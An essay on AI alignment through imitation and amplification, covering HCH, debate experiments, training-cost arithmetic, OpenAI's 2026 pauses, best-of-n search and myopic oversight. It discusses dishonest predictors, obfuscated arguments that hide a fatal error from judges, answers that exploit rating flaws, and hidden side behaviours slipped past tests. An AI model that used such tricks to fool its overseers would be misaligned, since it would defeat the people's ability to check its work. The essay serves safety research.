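In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano and a skeptical commenter tried to quantify the disagreement. The commenter's example was working out how to upload a human brain and run it at 10,000 times normal speed. He thought this would take at least the equivalent of a year of a competent scientist's general reasoning, with new knowledge building on old. If short-lived people did that reasoning together, each acting like a transistor in a computer, he argued that they would in effect be building an AI that nobody had made safe. Well-meaning people would either refuse to go ahead or take the risk.

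Christiano asked the commenter whether he really believed that 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, couldn't match one scientist thinking for a year. The commenter said he didn't, and that it was plausible that large teams of one-week scientists could safely reproduce any human intellectual progress. He was more doubtful about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each, and he thought that even ten million ten-minute scientists couldn't replace a single one-week scientist unless they acted as human transistors.

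| Team | Total thinking time | What it has to match | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 scientists, one week each | about 1,900 years | one scientist for a year | about 1,900 to 1 |
| 10 million scientists, ten minutes each | about 190 years | one scientist for a week | about 10,000 to 1 |
| 1 trillion scientists, ten minutes each | about 19 million years | the 100,000 one-week scientists | about 10,000 to 1 |

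The commenter accepted the first team but doubted the other two, although they have more spare time relative to what they must match. He was worried about the time needed to catch up. He guessed that a new scientist could absorb all the relevant earlier work in a day or two, even if it represented centuries of reasoning, which leaves five or six days of a week for new work. With ten minutes each, nobody finishes catching up, however many people there are. He compared the scientists to alchemists with careers of thirty minutes instead of thirty years, who must hand everything on to the next generation before they die.

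By his estimate, the one-day limit that Christiano often used is too short, because a person who needs a day or two to catch up would have no time left. The scheme could allow a week instead, but then each example of human work would take seven times as long.

Another commenter doubted that even a week was enough. He noted that some calculations are easy to hand over because the next person needs only a small record. In the simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as planning production at the lowest cost, that record is a single table of numbers. Creative research is often harder to hand over because a researcher remembers where they have already looked, why they gave up on certain ideas, and how a failure in one place changed their view of another. He could easily imagine a scientist spending the whole week absorbing what earlier scientists had learned, then being replaced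 by another who does the same.

He also thought that findings in one branch of a problem are often useful in others. If one group finds that a certain material cracks when cold, a group working on another part of the machine should hear about it, but in a tree people only talk to those directly above and below them. Christiano replied that sideways messages save time without adding any ability, since a person who needs another branch's results can have their own helpers repeat its work. This is correct in principle, but it shows how much his argument relies on ignoring the amount of extra work required.

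Christiano planned to spread the large shared state over many people too. *Capability amplification* lets people send each other pointers, which work like phone numbers for people who each hold part of the information. A pointer can lead to someone who holds more pointers, so a one-line message can refer to a whole library. Later versions add a large external memory and let people run programs on it. However, having access to the library doesn't make anyone understand it, and a new arrival still has to know which question to ask. Christiano said it was an open question whether this could work, and he asked for examples of scientific understanding that many short-lived people couldn't share.

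### What the complexity results prove

Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by how much time or memory they take to solve. In 2020, Hubinger used these classes to compare several alignment proposals, including imitative amplification. He assumed a human who can do only a modest amount of work on each question, a perfectly trained model, and a tree with no limit on its depth.

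*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* proves that the ordinary form of HCH, in which people exchange plain messages, can solve every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, however long it takes. The follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, extends this result to problems that may take exponentially long. When people can also send pointers, HCH can solve any problem that a computer can decide.

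A proof of this kind can treat a computer as a row of cells that all update together at each step. Each cell's new content depends only on its own previous content and that of its two neighbours. To learn what is in one cell after 100 steps, a person asks three helpers what was in the three relevant cells after 99 steps. Each helper asks three more people about step 98, and so on back to the starting contents, which everyone can look up. Each person then applies one fixed rule to the three symbols they get back.

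These people are human transistors. The proof therefore shows that HCH can in principle do enormously difficult work, but it relies on the method that Yudkowsky considered unsafe. It doesn't show that people who understand what they are doing could do equally difficult work.

It also leaves out the amount of work required. For a calculation of only 100 steps, the bottom level of the tree has 3 to the power of 100 people, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Most of them answer a question that someone else also answers, so a system that stored answers would need only 10,201 of them. A trained model could avoid repeated work in a similar way. But the classes in these results include calculations whose length doubles with each symbol added to the problem, and storing answers doesn't make those practical.

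*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a related obstacle for AI systems that explain their work to people. An AI may be able to do a calculation in a few steps that only another AI can check. Breaking every step into pieces that a human can check may produce an explanation far too long for the AI to write out. So a developer who requires steps that people can follow might lose most of the AI's advantage, even though a human-readable version exists in theory.

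### Trials with people

Christiano told Yudkowsky that one obvious way to change his mind was to "actually run the experiment." He didn't mean the Hessian-free task itself, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. Rohin Shah, who summarized the exchange in his Alignment Newsletter, also wanted experiments. He had a weak intuition that many important tasks can't easily be decomposed, but was optimistic that researchers could find out whether this was true.

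The nonprofit Ought took up the idea under the name "factored cognition", in which people solve a problem through many small pieces of work, each done with little knowledge of the rest. In its relay programming trials, a programmer worked on a puzzle for about ten minutes and then handed the code and notes to someone who hadn't seen it. The trials are a good way to study how much catching up slows the work, but they are less informative about research, because the puzzles had known answers that a good programmer could find alone.

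In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano said there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break up tasks like designing Hessian-free optimization without acting as human transistors. If so, he expected good demonstrations within about one to two years. For a hard task, he expected ordinary people to stand in for some branches of the tree of subtasks, rather than anyone acting out the whole tree. A skeptic could pick any branch and demand to see it worked out in detail.

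Two years later, another commenter asked whether the demonstrations had appeared. "I think not," Christiano replied. He saw reasonable progress on easier questions that raised basically the same problems, but it was "much slower than I had hoped." Some of the work now used physics questions, which he considered even easier, and he said that enough progress on those would satisfy the spirit of his forecast. He invited the commenter to check again in a year and to treat a continued lack of progress as more evidence against him.

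The physics questions came from research on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with Christiano, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate and amplification both rely on a tree of questions and answers like the one in HCH. Amplification builds an answer from the branches. In a debate, the two sides follow only the branch they disagree about, so the judge examines only a small part of the tree. Researchers can therefore use debate to test, with little effort, whether breaking up an expert's argument lets a non-expert judge it.

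In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested this with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems in the rules, but they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was extremely hard to find.

For example, a dishonest debater might claim that the product of two enormous primes has no factors. The debater divides the range of possible factors into a million intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. All but one or two of these claims are true. The honest debater may know that the number has factors, because a quick test can establish this without finding them, but can't say which intervals contain them. If the judge checks an interval at random, it will almost certainly contain no factor.

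In the physics debates, the honest side similarly knew there was a mistake but couldn't say where. The judge can't reject an argument just because the opponent says "there must be a mistake somewhere", since a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Another expert's suspicion doesn't help unless that expert can explain the reason for it to the judge.

Amplification has the same weakness. If the person at the top happens to split a question into pieces like these, every helper can report that their piece looks sound even though the combined answer is wrong. The experiments show that a group can't rely on checking pieces one at a time, even when the pieces are small and the checkers are competent, but they don't show that this failure is common when nobody is trying to deceive the judge. Researchers have since designed debate rules that limit the trick, but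 only for arguments that don't depend on tiny changes in how likely each step is to be true.

By 2022 some alignment researchers thought everyday experience had shown that the answer was no. In *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment*, John Wentworth argued that breaking a hard problem into pieces is itself very hard, and that anyone who has worked in a large organization has seen how badly people do it. He warned that the post was a deliberately uncharitable statement of his intuitions. The comparison is fair for trees of people, but large organizations also suffer from office politics and mixed motives. Copies of one cooperative person might have less of both, but they would all share the same blind spots.

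### Decomposition by language models

Language models have made large trees practical to run. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move came from a separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, whose prompt included the current position and the previous move but no earlier moves.

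Even a low error rate would normally ruin a task this long. A model that is right 99.8% of the time would make about 2,100 mistakes in a million moves. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. They also threw out replies that were too long or in the wrong format, which they took as signs of confusion. At 99.8% accuracy, with independent errors, a wrong answer gets three votes ahead of the right one less than once in a hundred million moves. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

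This is strong evidence that unreliable parts don't have to make a large system unreliable, which had been a serious worry about trees of imperfect imitators. The system also needed only slightly more than three calls per move. But Meyerson and colleagues broke the task into steps themselves and gave the model a known strategy that determines every move. The position of 20 discs fits in a few lines of text, so each call could carry out one simple step without absorbing a body of earlier research. Voting also can't correct a mistake that most of the calls share.

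In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, the model handles more of the decomposition itself. The system stores a long text in a programming environment instead of giving it all to the model at once. The model writes code to look through the text, cuts it into parts, sends questions about the parts to other model calls, and combines the answers. It can work with texts up to a hundred times longer than it could read in a single input. The method is close to Christiano's proposal to give people a large external memory and let them run programs on it.

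The largest gains came on a task that involves finding every pair of entries in a long list that meets some condition. GPT-5 alone scored below 0.1% on a measure that penalizes both missed and false pairs, while GPT-5 in the recursive system scored 58%. Nobody told the model how to divide up each question, so this is better evidence for Christiano than the Tower of Hanoi result. But the task is easy to divide, since a model can classify each entry separately and use a few lines of code to find the pairs. The tree was also only one level deep in these experiments, because the helpers were ordinary model calls that couldn't call other helpers. Finally, GPT-5's developers trained it with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so its skill at dividing up a problem may not come from copying people.

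## What slower and costlier training means in a race

Even if expert work divides into short tasks, a developer who trains an imitator may need so much more computing power or human labour than its rivals that they finish first. Yudkowsky raised both concerns in the 2018 exchange. His largest figures came from one scheme for getting untrusted AI systems to produce honest imitations.

### A million predictors

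A network that predicts a person well may do so only until it sees a chance to do something else. Christiano's answer, as Yudkowsky understood it at the time, was to train a million predictors, varied enough that at least one simply aims to predict faithfully. Wherever their predictions differed, the developer would find out what a real person does and discard the predictors that got it wrong. This takes a million times as much training as a single predictor.

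The scheme also uses up human time. Yudkowsky imagined a tree of people sending a quadrillion messages, and supposed that fake versions of a billion of them could corrupt the final output. To make room for the fakes, a dishonest predictor has to take only 0.0001% of the probability away from the honest messages. Each time a real person acts, it has therefore given that action a probability lower than the honest predictor did by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁶. After n samples of human behaviour, the odds in favour of the honest predictor have grown by

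(1 − 10⁻⁶)⁻ⁿ ≈ e^(n / 1,000,000).

A million samples multiply the odds by only e, about 2.7, so reaching 1,000 to 1 takes seven million. With a million predictors, some can make risky guesses about what people will do, and Yudkowsky estimated that a thousand of them could gain a thousandfold advantage by luck. Outweighing these lucky predictors takes odds of about a million to one, which requires 14 million samples. He thought, but wasn't sure, that the developer might need this many for every bad predictor.

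Each sample is a day of someone's thinking. Fourteen million samples would therefore take about 38,000 years of thinking, or more than 380 years for a pool of 100 vetted people. If each of a million bad predictors required its own 14 million samples, the work would occupy eight billion people for almost five years.

Yudkowsky saw two further obstacles. First, his method compares the probabilities that the predictors give to every possible message, and there are about 10¹⁴³ messages of 100 characters, even using only lower-case letters and spaces, though he said he might be missing a mathematical trick. Second, he saw no obvious way to make the scheme work with imperfect imitations. This may be because the test can reject an honest predictor before a dishonest one. An honest predictor whose ordinary errors add 0.01 nats of loss per message does 10,000 times worse on the test than an otherwise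 perfect predictor that shifts a millionth of its probability to lies.

Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would leave him "out of luck." But he had proposed the large ensemble only as one possible approach, and he had since become pessimistic about it, even in a version where a single network replaces all million predictors. He now put more hope in oversight and testing.

He also disputed the number of samples. His best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number would be enough for each bad predictor. He didn't explain how, but carefully chosen questions can be far more informative than random ones. If the honest predictor gives the person's actual answer a 90% chance and the dishonest one gives it 10%, that answer multiplies the odds in favour of the honest one by nine, and four such answers multiply them by more than 6,000. Such questions are hard to find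 when a dishonest predictor spreads its lies thinly across many answers. Yudkowsky had also ruled out letting an untrusted superintelligence choose what to ask, because it could use its questions to study human behaviour.

At one sample per bad predictor, a million predictors would take up to a million days of human work. At $500 a day, that would cost $500 million, and 14 million days would cost $7 billion. A large AI company could pay for either, so trust is a tighter constraint than money. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could find millions of people smart and good enough for a random sample of them to form a trustworthy system, while Christiano said needing a million people wouldn't be a dealbreaker.

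### The cost of amplification itself

Without the ensemble, the developer still has to run amplification but never needs the whole tree of people, because the current model answers the subquestions. If a person asks ten subquestions, one amplified answer takes ten model calls plus the work of choosing the questions and combining the results, however deep the tree it stands in for.

Christiano and colleagues measured the extra training required in 2018 on five small algorithmic problems. In one, a fixed shuffle sends each of 64 positions to another, and the task is to find where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. For 32 shuffles, the program standing in for the human queries the model for the item's position after 16, then for where an item starting from that position ends up after 16 more. At first the program can handle only two or three shuffles, by looking up single ones. Once the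 model has learned those answers, the program can use them for four to seven shuffles, and so on. The other problems included finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points and working out a variable's value from a chain of definitions.

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained a network directly on correct answers. The amplified network had only elementary facts, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, and the program's way of combining them. It still learned all five tasks, with "at worst a modest slowdown". It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because the amplified system had to produce each training answer before the network could learn from it. Each answer took between three and ten calls to the model and to a second network that predicted the program's decisions. Training then used each answer about ten times,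 so producing answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them. A separate machine generated the answers in parallel, so the total time stayed the same.

Direct training took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the program, depending on the task. If each query had been a full day's work for a person, the task with the most queries would have taken one person 66 years, or Yudkowsky's 100 vetted people 240 days each.

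These figures are encouraging, but the program had an exact method for breaking up every question. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, because predicting a real person's decisions might require a good language model. OpenAI, where they did the work, wrote in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) that the goal was to match direct training with less information, not to surpass it.

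Amplification is meant for questions where nobody can supply correct answers, such as how to design a transit system. On those questions, a rival would train on a convenient score, such as user satisfaction, and might get a more capable system for less money. The experiments also left out this competitor, which is the one that matters in a race, so the factor of two over direct training doesn't show how large its advantage would be.

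Hubinger gave imitative amplification no numerical rating, but he gave reasons why it might or might not compete with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may be more expensive when the system has to gather its own experience in complex environments, especially real ones, and learns little from each attempt. Predicting text is simple by comparison. But he noted that this saving is irrelevant if only reinforcement learning can produce a powerful system.

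He also considered the effort needed to inspect each model for deception. The amplified human can inspect the model whenever the system the model copies changes, or training can continuously reward the model for passing inspection. Continuous inspection may take much more of the overseer's effort, but it makes the model more likely to pass. It also risks teaching the model to look safe to the inspector without being safe. To save human time, developers can let the model play the human's part in a fixed share of cases, or whenever it is confident.

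### A teacher too good to copy

In the 2018 experiments, the teacher was only slightly better than the student, and the problems grew larger only after the student reached 85% accuracy. Over many rounds, the human with AI help may start giving answers that no network of the student's size can reproduce. According to a participant in a later email discussion, Christiano considered this a big problem for imitative amplification.

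Suppose the teacher multiplies 1,437 by 1,462 and writes 2,100,894. A student too small to do the multiplication can still learn that the answer has seven digits, starts with 2 and ends in 4, so its closest imitation guesses the middle digits. "About 2.1 million" would be far more useful, but the teacher never writes that, so imitation training discourages it. The block-stacking robot had the same problem, and amplification makes it worse each time the teacher improves and the student doesn't keep up.

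The developer can train a larger student, which costs more, or hold the teacher back, which slows progress. The participant who reported Christiano's view suggested holding the teacher back. The teacher would simplify its answers, as adults do for children, and raise the difficulty until the student stopped learning well, then try something easier. He got no reply to the idea. This approach would prevent useless copies, but finding the right level takes trial and error, and each failed attempt uses up training time.

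A student can avoid some of this if it finds a shorter way to compute the teacher's answers. Hubinger considered such compression necessary for competitive training. He also noted that it could make the student stronger than the teacher that is supposed to inspect it.

### From a slowdown to a delay

Yudkowsky's limit for the slowdown was about 20 to 1. Christiano was stricter, and wrote that "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed." The equivalent delay in years depends on how fast everyone's computing power is growing.

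Suppose that rivals can train a certain system today with an amount of compute C, and that the safe method needs k times as much. If the careful developer also has C today, and its compute grows by a factor of g each year, it will have C · gᵗ after t years. It can train an equivalent system when C · gᵗ = k · C, which gives

t = ln k / ln g.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold (*Trends in AI* dashboard, updated November 2026). Growth could slow, because the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. The table shows the delay in years at each rate.

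| Extra training cost | 2.5x a year | 4x a year | 5x a year | 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 times | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 20 times | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 times | 15.1 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 7.7 |

At fivefold annual growth, a developer with a tenfold penalty would in November 2026 be training systems its rivals could have trained in mid-2025. With a millionfold penalty, it would be training systems they could have trained in the spring of 2018, when Yudkowsky and Christiano had their exchange, if the trend had held that far back.

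Yudkowsky's limit of 20 to 1 amounts to a delay of just under two years. Elsewhere in the exchange, he estimated that all the added difficulties of alignment would "extremely plausibly" take an extra two years of development. Those two years would be spent solving new research problems, so a developer who faced both delays in sequence could end up almost four years behind.

The formula assumes constant growth, which may not hold. The leading laboratories have expanded faster than the world's supply of AI compute, and Epoch AI expects that once they hold a much larger share of it, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the industry makes chips. Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit developers would reach around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and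 nothing else changed, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, and a tenfold penalty would take 1.8 years to make up instead of 1.4.

Better algorithms shorten the delay. If improvements available to everyone make training three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and a tenfold penalty delays a developer by about ten months. A developer that starts with ten times its rivals' compute can absorb that penalty with no delay.

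The formula also treats k as fixed. If the penalty doubled each year because better models needed more oversight or larger students, the careful developer would fall another five months behind every year at fivefold growth. The formula covers only training. Distillation is supposed to make the finished model cost about as much to run as any other of its size, but if users had to run the amplified system itself, they would pay the extra cost on every question.

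### Arriving after the danger

Yudkowsky also worried about timing, a problem that better sampling or cheaper training wouldn't solve. If imitating humans exactly takes more ability than most dangerous uses of AI, the first system able to learn it will come after the first system able to do great harm.

If a sufficiently faithful copy takes r times as much compute as the first dangerous system, and compute grows by a factor of g each year, the copy arrives ln r / ln g years later. With fivefold yearly growth, a ratio of 100 means a delay of almost three years, and any slowdown from amplification adds to that delay. Nobody has measured r, and it depends on how faithful the copy has to be.

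The argument returned when Hubinger, writing as evhub (2021) in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, proposed training a model whose only goal is to produce the output that some safe process, such as HCH, would have produced. A commenter, Edouard Harris, illustrated the idea with Bob, a smart and trustworthy man. A copy of Bob's brain running a million times faster could do a million years of thinking in one year, and a model trained to act like Bob might do the same work.

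Yudkowsky replied to Harris that nobody gets a "high-fidelity copy of Bob" that can do the work of an army of Bobs "until many years after the world otherwise ends." He argued that the imperfect Bobs available earlier would kill everyone if developers scaled them up to do vast amounts of work. Harris took this to mean that accurate copying is much harder than the easiest way to build a general AI, so somebody else would have built a general AI several years before accurate copying was possible. Yudkowsky agreed that this was closer to his view.

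Hubinger accepted this as a legitimate reply to anyone who proposes straightforward imitative amplification. He said his own plan differed because it relied on training a model that really has imitation as its goal, instead of trusting any model that behaves like Bob. But he too suspected that HCH wasn't powerful enough for a pivotal act. He wanted to train imitations of HCH because it is too inefficient to run directly.

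In another online discussion, a critic of imitation argued that a copy must include a person's values to be safe, whereas a dangerous optimizer needs only a rough idea of them, enough to know that people will resist. A defender replied that an AI trying to take over the world would have to model people's strategic thinking very well, including how to fool them, so the optimizer's head start might be small. He also argued that small errors in copied values are much less dangerous than small errors in a reward, because a slightly inaccurate copy of a human still cares whether people live.

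The success of language models answers only part of the late-arrival argument. Useful imitators of human writing came early, but a writing assistant can be good without staying trustworthy as one of a million copies working together. Requiring that much fidelity could raise r, and Christiano hoped to avoid the requirement by making sure that bad copies were merely incompetent.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

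These delays matter only if other developers won't wait. In August 2026, however, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The pause followed a security incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, along with early evidence that OpenAI's next model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

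OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of its research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted "11 days".

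The delay formula can also convert a delay into an equivalent increase in cost. At fivefold annual growth, a delay of t years is equivalent to multiplying the cost of compute by 5ᵗ, so the two pauses, which total 25 days, are equivalent to paying about 12% more for compute. Multiplying the cost by ten would be equivalent to a delay about twenty times as long.

OpenAI also accepted a lasting increase in compute use from its expanded monitoring, which covers all reinforcement learning with tools for models above a certain capability. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. Even if all of OpenAI's training needed 20% more compute, the delay would be only about six weeks.

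So at least one leading developer will wait when it sees an immediate danger, and will accept what Help Net Security calls significant costs and delays to its research. This is weaker evidence that it would adopt a slower way of training. New chips keep arriving during a pause, so the developer can resume with as much hardware as it would have had without the pause, whereas a constant cost penalty keeps it behind for as long as it uses the method. OpenAI said the August measures had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and PYMNTS quoted this in a report that contrasted OpenAI with a rival that was speeding up, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

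## Adding reward and search to recover capability

A developer who finds pure imitation too weak can start with the imitator and add some optimization. For example, the block-stacking robot always fails when it copies a fast human as closely as it can. If it instead tries different movements and gets a high rating whenever the blocks end up stacked, it will learn to stack them by moving slowly.

In the usual form of approval-based amplification, the model writes two answers to a question, the human picks the better one, and training makes answers like it more likely. The human can ask the model subquestions before choosing, and training treats their answers the same way. A small model no longer has to reproduce an answer it can't produce reliably. It can write "about 2.1 million" instead, if the human prefers that to a seven-digit guess.

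One participant in an online discussion of amplification gave another reason to expect reward to help. A model trained on approval only has to write a good answer, which can be easier than predicting a person's answer word by word.

### Keeping the best of many answers

The developer can also leave the imitator as it is and search through its answers. In best-of-n sampling, the imitator writes n answers, a person or a trained rating model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-rated one. If the imitator gives a certain kind of answer with probability p, the chance that at least one of the n answers is of that kind is

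1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n · p.

Best-of-n can therefore make any kind of answer at most n times as likely. With 100 samples, something the imitated person would write once in a million answers appears at most once in ten thousand. The limit is the same for brilliant and harmful answers, and the rating determines which kind becomes more likely.

Suppose one answer in a hundred is excellent and scores 9 out of 10. One in a million is worthless but scores 10 by exploiting a flaw in the rating, and the rest score 5.

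| Answers sampled | Kept answer is excellent | Kept answer exploits the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 63% |

A moderate search greatly improves the system at almost no risk, but a very large one ruins it. Real ratings have flaws of many sizes, so nobody knows in advance how much search is too much. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that choosing outputs by an imperfect score often makes a loss of real quality inevitable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion about training that optimizes hard for an imperfect score. It also describes a version of best-of-n that penalizes answers far from the original model's usual output, but warns that gentler optimization doesn't fix an unreliable score.

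Training on approval doesn't even have the factor-of-n limit. If the model happens to give an answer that fools the rater, training makes it give that answer more often, which leads to further reinforcement.

### Does competing require search?

Christiano thought a system would need search to be competitive, whether or not it was trained with reward. In a comment thread about his essay against mimicry, he wrote that searching over many actions for the one with the highest estimated value "is a pretty good algorithm", and that a system must be able to use it when it runs in order to compete. For example, an engineer whose software generates 10,000 bridge designs and keeps the best will usually do better than one who builds the first design they think of.

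Christiano added that amplification optimizes even without reward, because the people in the tree are already looking for good answers and amplification makes them better at finding them. He concluded that an overseer's exploitable weaknesses will cause trouble either way, so developers have to fix them even if they avoid reward.

Another commenter replied that it matters who runs the search. An overseer knows the situation, so they can decide how many candidates to try and avoid generating ones likely to exploit a flaw in the scoring. For example, someone who needs a charity slogan might ask for twenty that state only true facts. Reinforcement learning searches without this judgement, so its designer has to choose the safeguards in advance and apply them to every situation.

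Christiano hoped to address the weaknesses mainly through "security amplification", which means organizing copies of an overseer so that the group is harder to manipulate than one person. He acknowledged that this could remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, not those that training introduced. The commenter also worried that dividing a task into pieces is like programming and can introduce mistakes of its own.

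Hubinger, by contrast, wanted researchers to find out first whether imitative amplification works. His main reason was that perfect imitative training would produce HCH, a tree of people whose interactions researchers can reason about. Perfect training on approval would produce a different tree, in which each person consults models optimized for human approval. Hubinger thought human approval could very likely be gamed, which would make that tree unsafe.

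A developer might try to get the benefits of both imitation and reward by having people write their own answer first and then rate how close the model's answer comes to it. Hubinger was skeptical because the raters would still read the model's answer, which could change how they think about the rating.

He also thought imitation could be more competitive than its critics assumed. Imitating written answers is a language-modelling problem, so it benefits from general progress on language models. Trainers can also focus on the most important examples without changing what perfect training would produce. If imitation still fell short, they could first train a model to imitate HCH, then use its ratings as the reward for training a second model.

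William Saunders, who also worked on amplification, wanted to use imitation as much as possible and approval only where necessary. He thought imitation was probably safer for any problem that people can divide up and solve without a search. But he worried that many problems can't be solved this way, such as finding better ways to divide up problems than people already use. If the people in the tree have to search for whatever gets the most approval, a perfect copy of the tree will do the same and have the same dangers as using approval directly.

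Imitation is therefore clearly different from approval only if the people follow rules against such searches and against running programs they don't understand. Saunders expected that writing such rules for a highly capable system could take a lot of extra alignment work. A commenter pointed out that strict rules make safety trivial, since a tree of people who answer only simple arithmetic questions is harmless. Hubinger agreed, and said he expected a tree of carefully instructed people to be uncompetitive more often than misaligned. In defending the safety of imitation this way, he concedes much of the objection that it will be too weak.

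### Optimized for X and only X

A developer who switches from imitation to a score gives up some assurance that the system does only what was intended. Yudkowsky calls this the X-and-only-X problem. In his example, X is solving a Rubik's Cube, which the developer can test by running the program on thousands of scrambled cubes and counting the moves. Suppose the program also does something hidden, Y, by using the computer's memory in a pattern that makes the hardware transmit mobile phone signals. Its score doesn't change, because it still solves every cube in the same number of moves.

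The developer could add a test for phone signals, but only after thinking of them, and there are countless other possibilities. No simple score measures whether the program was optimized only to solve cubes. A careless team can start training with just a test for solved cubes, while a careful team first has to solve new research problems.

In Christiano's slightly different description of the problem, reinforcement learning optimizes an agent only for X, but the agent it produces may itself be pursuing Y, in which case its actions serve both aims.

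An exact copy of a trustworthy person avoids these problems. If the person wouldn't hide a transmitter in a program, the copy won't either, and nobody has to list the possible unwanted behaviors. Yudkowsky asked how quickly this protection fades as the copy becomes less exact, and found that the rate depends on the kind of error.

He expected the protection to disappear very fast if the copy's output only has to be numerically close to the person's. A program of 10,000 characters that differs from the person's version in 50 places is 99.5% identical to it, but 50 characters can be enough to download and run a different program, and a clever adversary would look for such changes.

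A copy that behaves just like Christiano but is 5 IQ points less clever would keep most of the protection. It might solve the cube in more moves, but it wouldn't add a transmitter. Yudkowsky required that this be the only difference and that the developer know it is. Ordinary imitation training guarantees neither, because it reduces the average error in predicting the person without controlling where the remaining errors fall.

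Yudkowsky thought that if a copy only has to be indistinguishable from the original to human judges, nothing protects against harms that humans can't detect, which he said covers "an enormous amount of lethal territory". For the same reason, he didn't think people could make an untrusted superintelligence safe by inspecting its output.

Approval has the same weakness as the human judge, because a rating reflects only what the rater notices. An imitator's score drops, on average, whenever it is more likely than the person to make an addition, even one that no human could spot. A model trained on approval loses nothing for an addition that the rater misses, and it gains if the addition makes the answer look better. The freedom that lets the robot stack blocks slowly also lets a programming model add things that the human it learned from never would.

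### An overseer who can see the reasoning

Christiano planned to do without perfect imitation and rely on a smarter overseer, an approach he called informed oversight. To help the overseer understand the system's reasoning, he suggested having the system share its weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned, with a model that generates explanations. An overseer puzzled by how the cube program uses memory could then ask what the pattern is for, and the explanation would draw on whatever the system had learned about phone signals.

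Amplification is supposed to keep the overseer more capable than the system. Search makes this harder because it strengthens the system relative to the overseer. An overseer who is more capable than a system that gives the model's typical answer may not be more capable than one that picks the best of a million answers.

Christiano also needed a way to deal with rare cases, because a system may do well in every situation the overseer sees and badly in one that hardly ever comes up. He wanted methods that find the situations in which a system is especially likely to cause harm, prove that it won't cause harm, or reveal enough of its internal workings for people to see why it won't. His plan depended on these methods and on informed oversight. He considered both hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic.

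The participant who argued that word-by-word imitation can be the harder task also saw no benefit in avoiding reward, because any approach has to solve informed oversight anyway. This follows if oversight works completely, but it seems more likely to work only in part, and then the choice still matters. Systems trained by imitation and systems trained on approval may both have flaws that the overseer misses, but only training on approval rewards a system for finding them.

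Reward may also help the overseer find mistakes deep in a tree of subquestions, which can go unnoticed because training never visits those branches. The participant suggested that a debater rewarded for exposing such a mistake would have a reason to steer the judge towards it. But with obfuscated arguments like those in the physics debates, a debater sometimes knows that a mistake exists without knowing where, so it cannot direct the judge to it.

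### Rewarding steps but not outcomes

Some of the danger comes from rewarding a system for results it can influence over many steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a way to remove that incentive while keeping some of the benefit of reward. The agent learns from one step at a time, and an overseer who thinks further ahead scores each step.

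Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximizes

reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps.

MONA replaces the second term, so that the agent maximizes

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step.

The approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing what actually happens. So the agent gains nothing by setting up a trick for a later step, even one that nobody would have detected, unless the setup itself looks useful to the overseer.

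Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent can outperform an imitator. When the overseer correctly predicts how well things would go if an expert took over after each possible action, the highest-rated action is at least as good as the expert's own choice. For example, if the expert chooses a 5-point action 70% of the time and an 8-point action 30% of the time, a perfect imitator averages 5.9 points, while a perfect MONA agent always chooses the 8-point action. The proof measures quality by the specified reward, so it doesn't cover mistakes in that reward.

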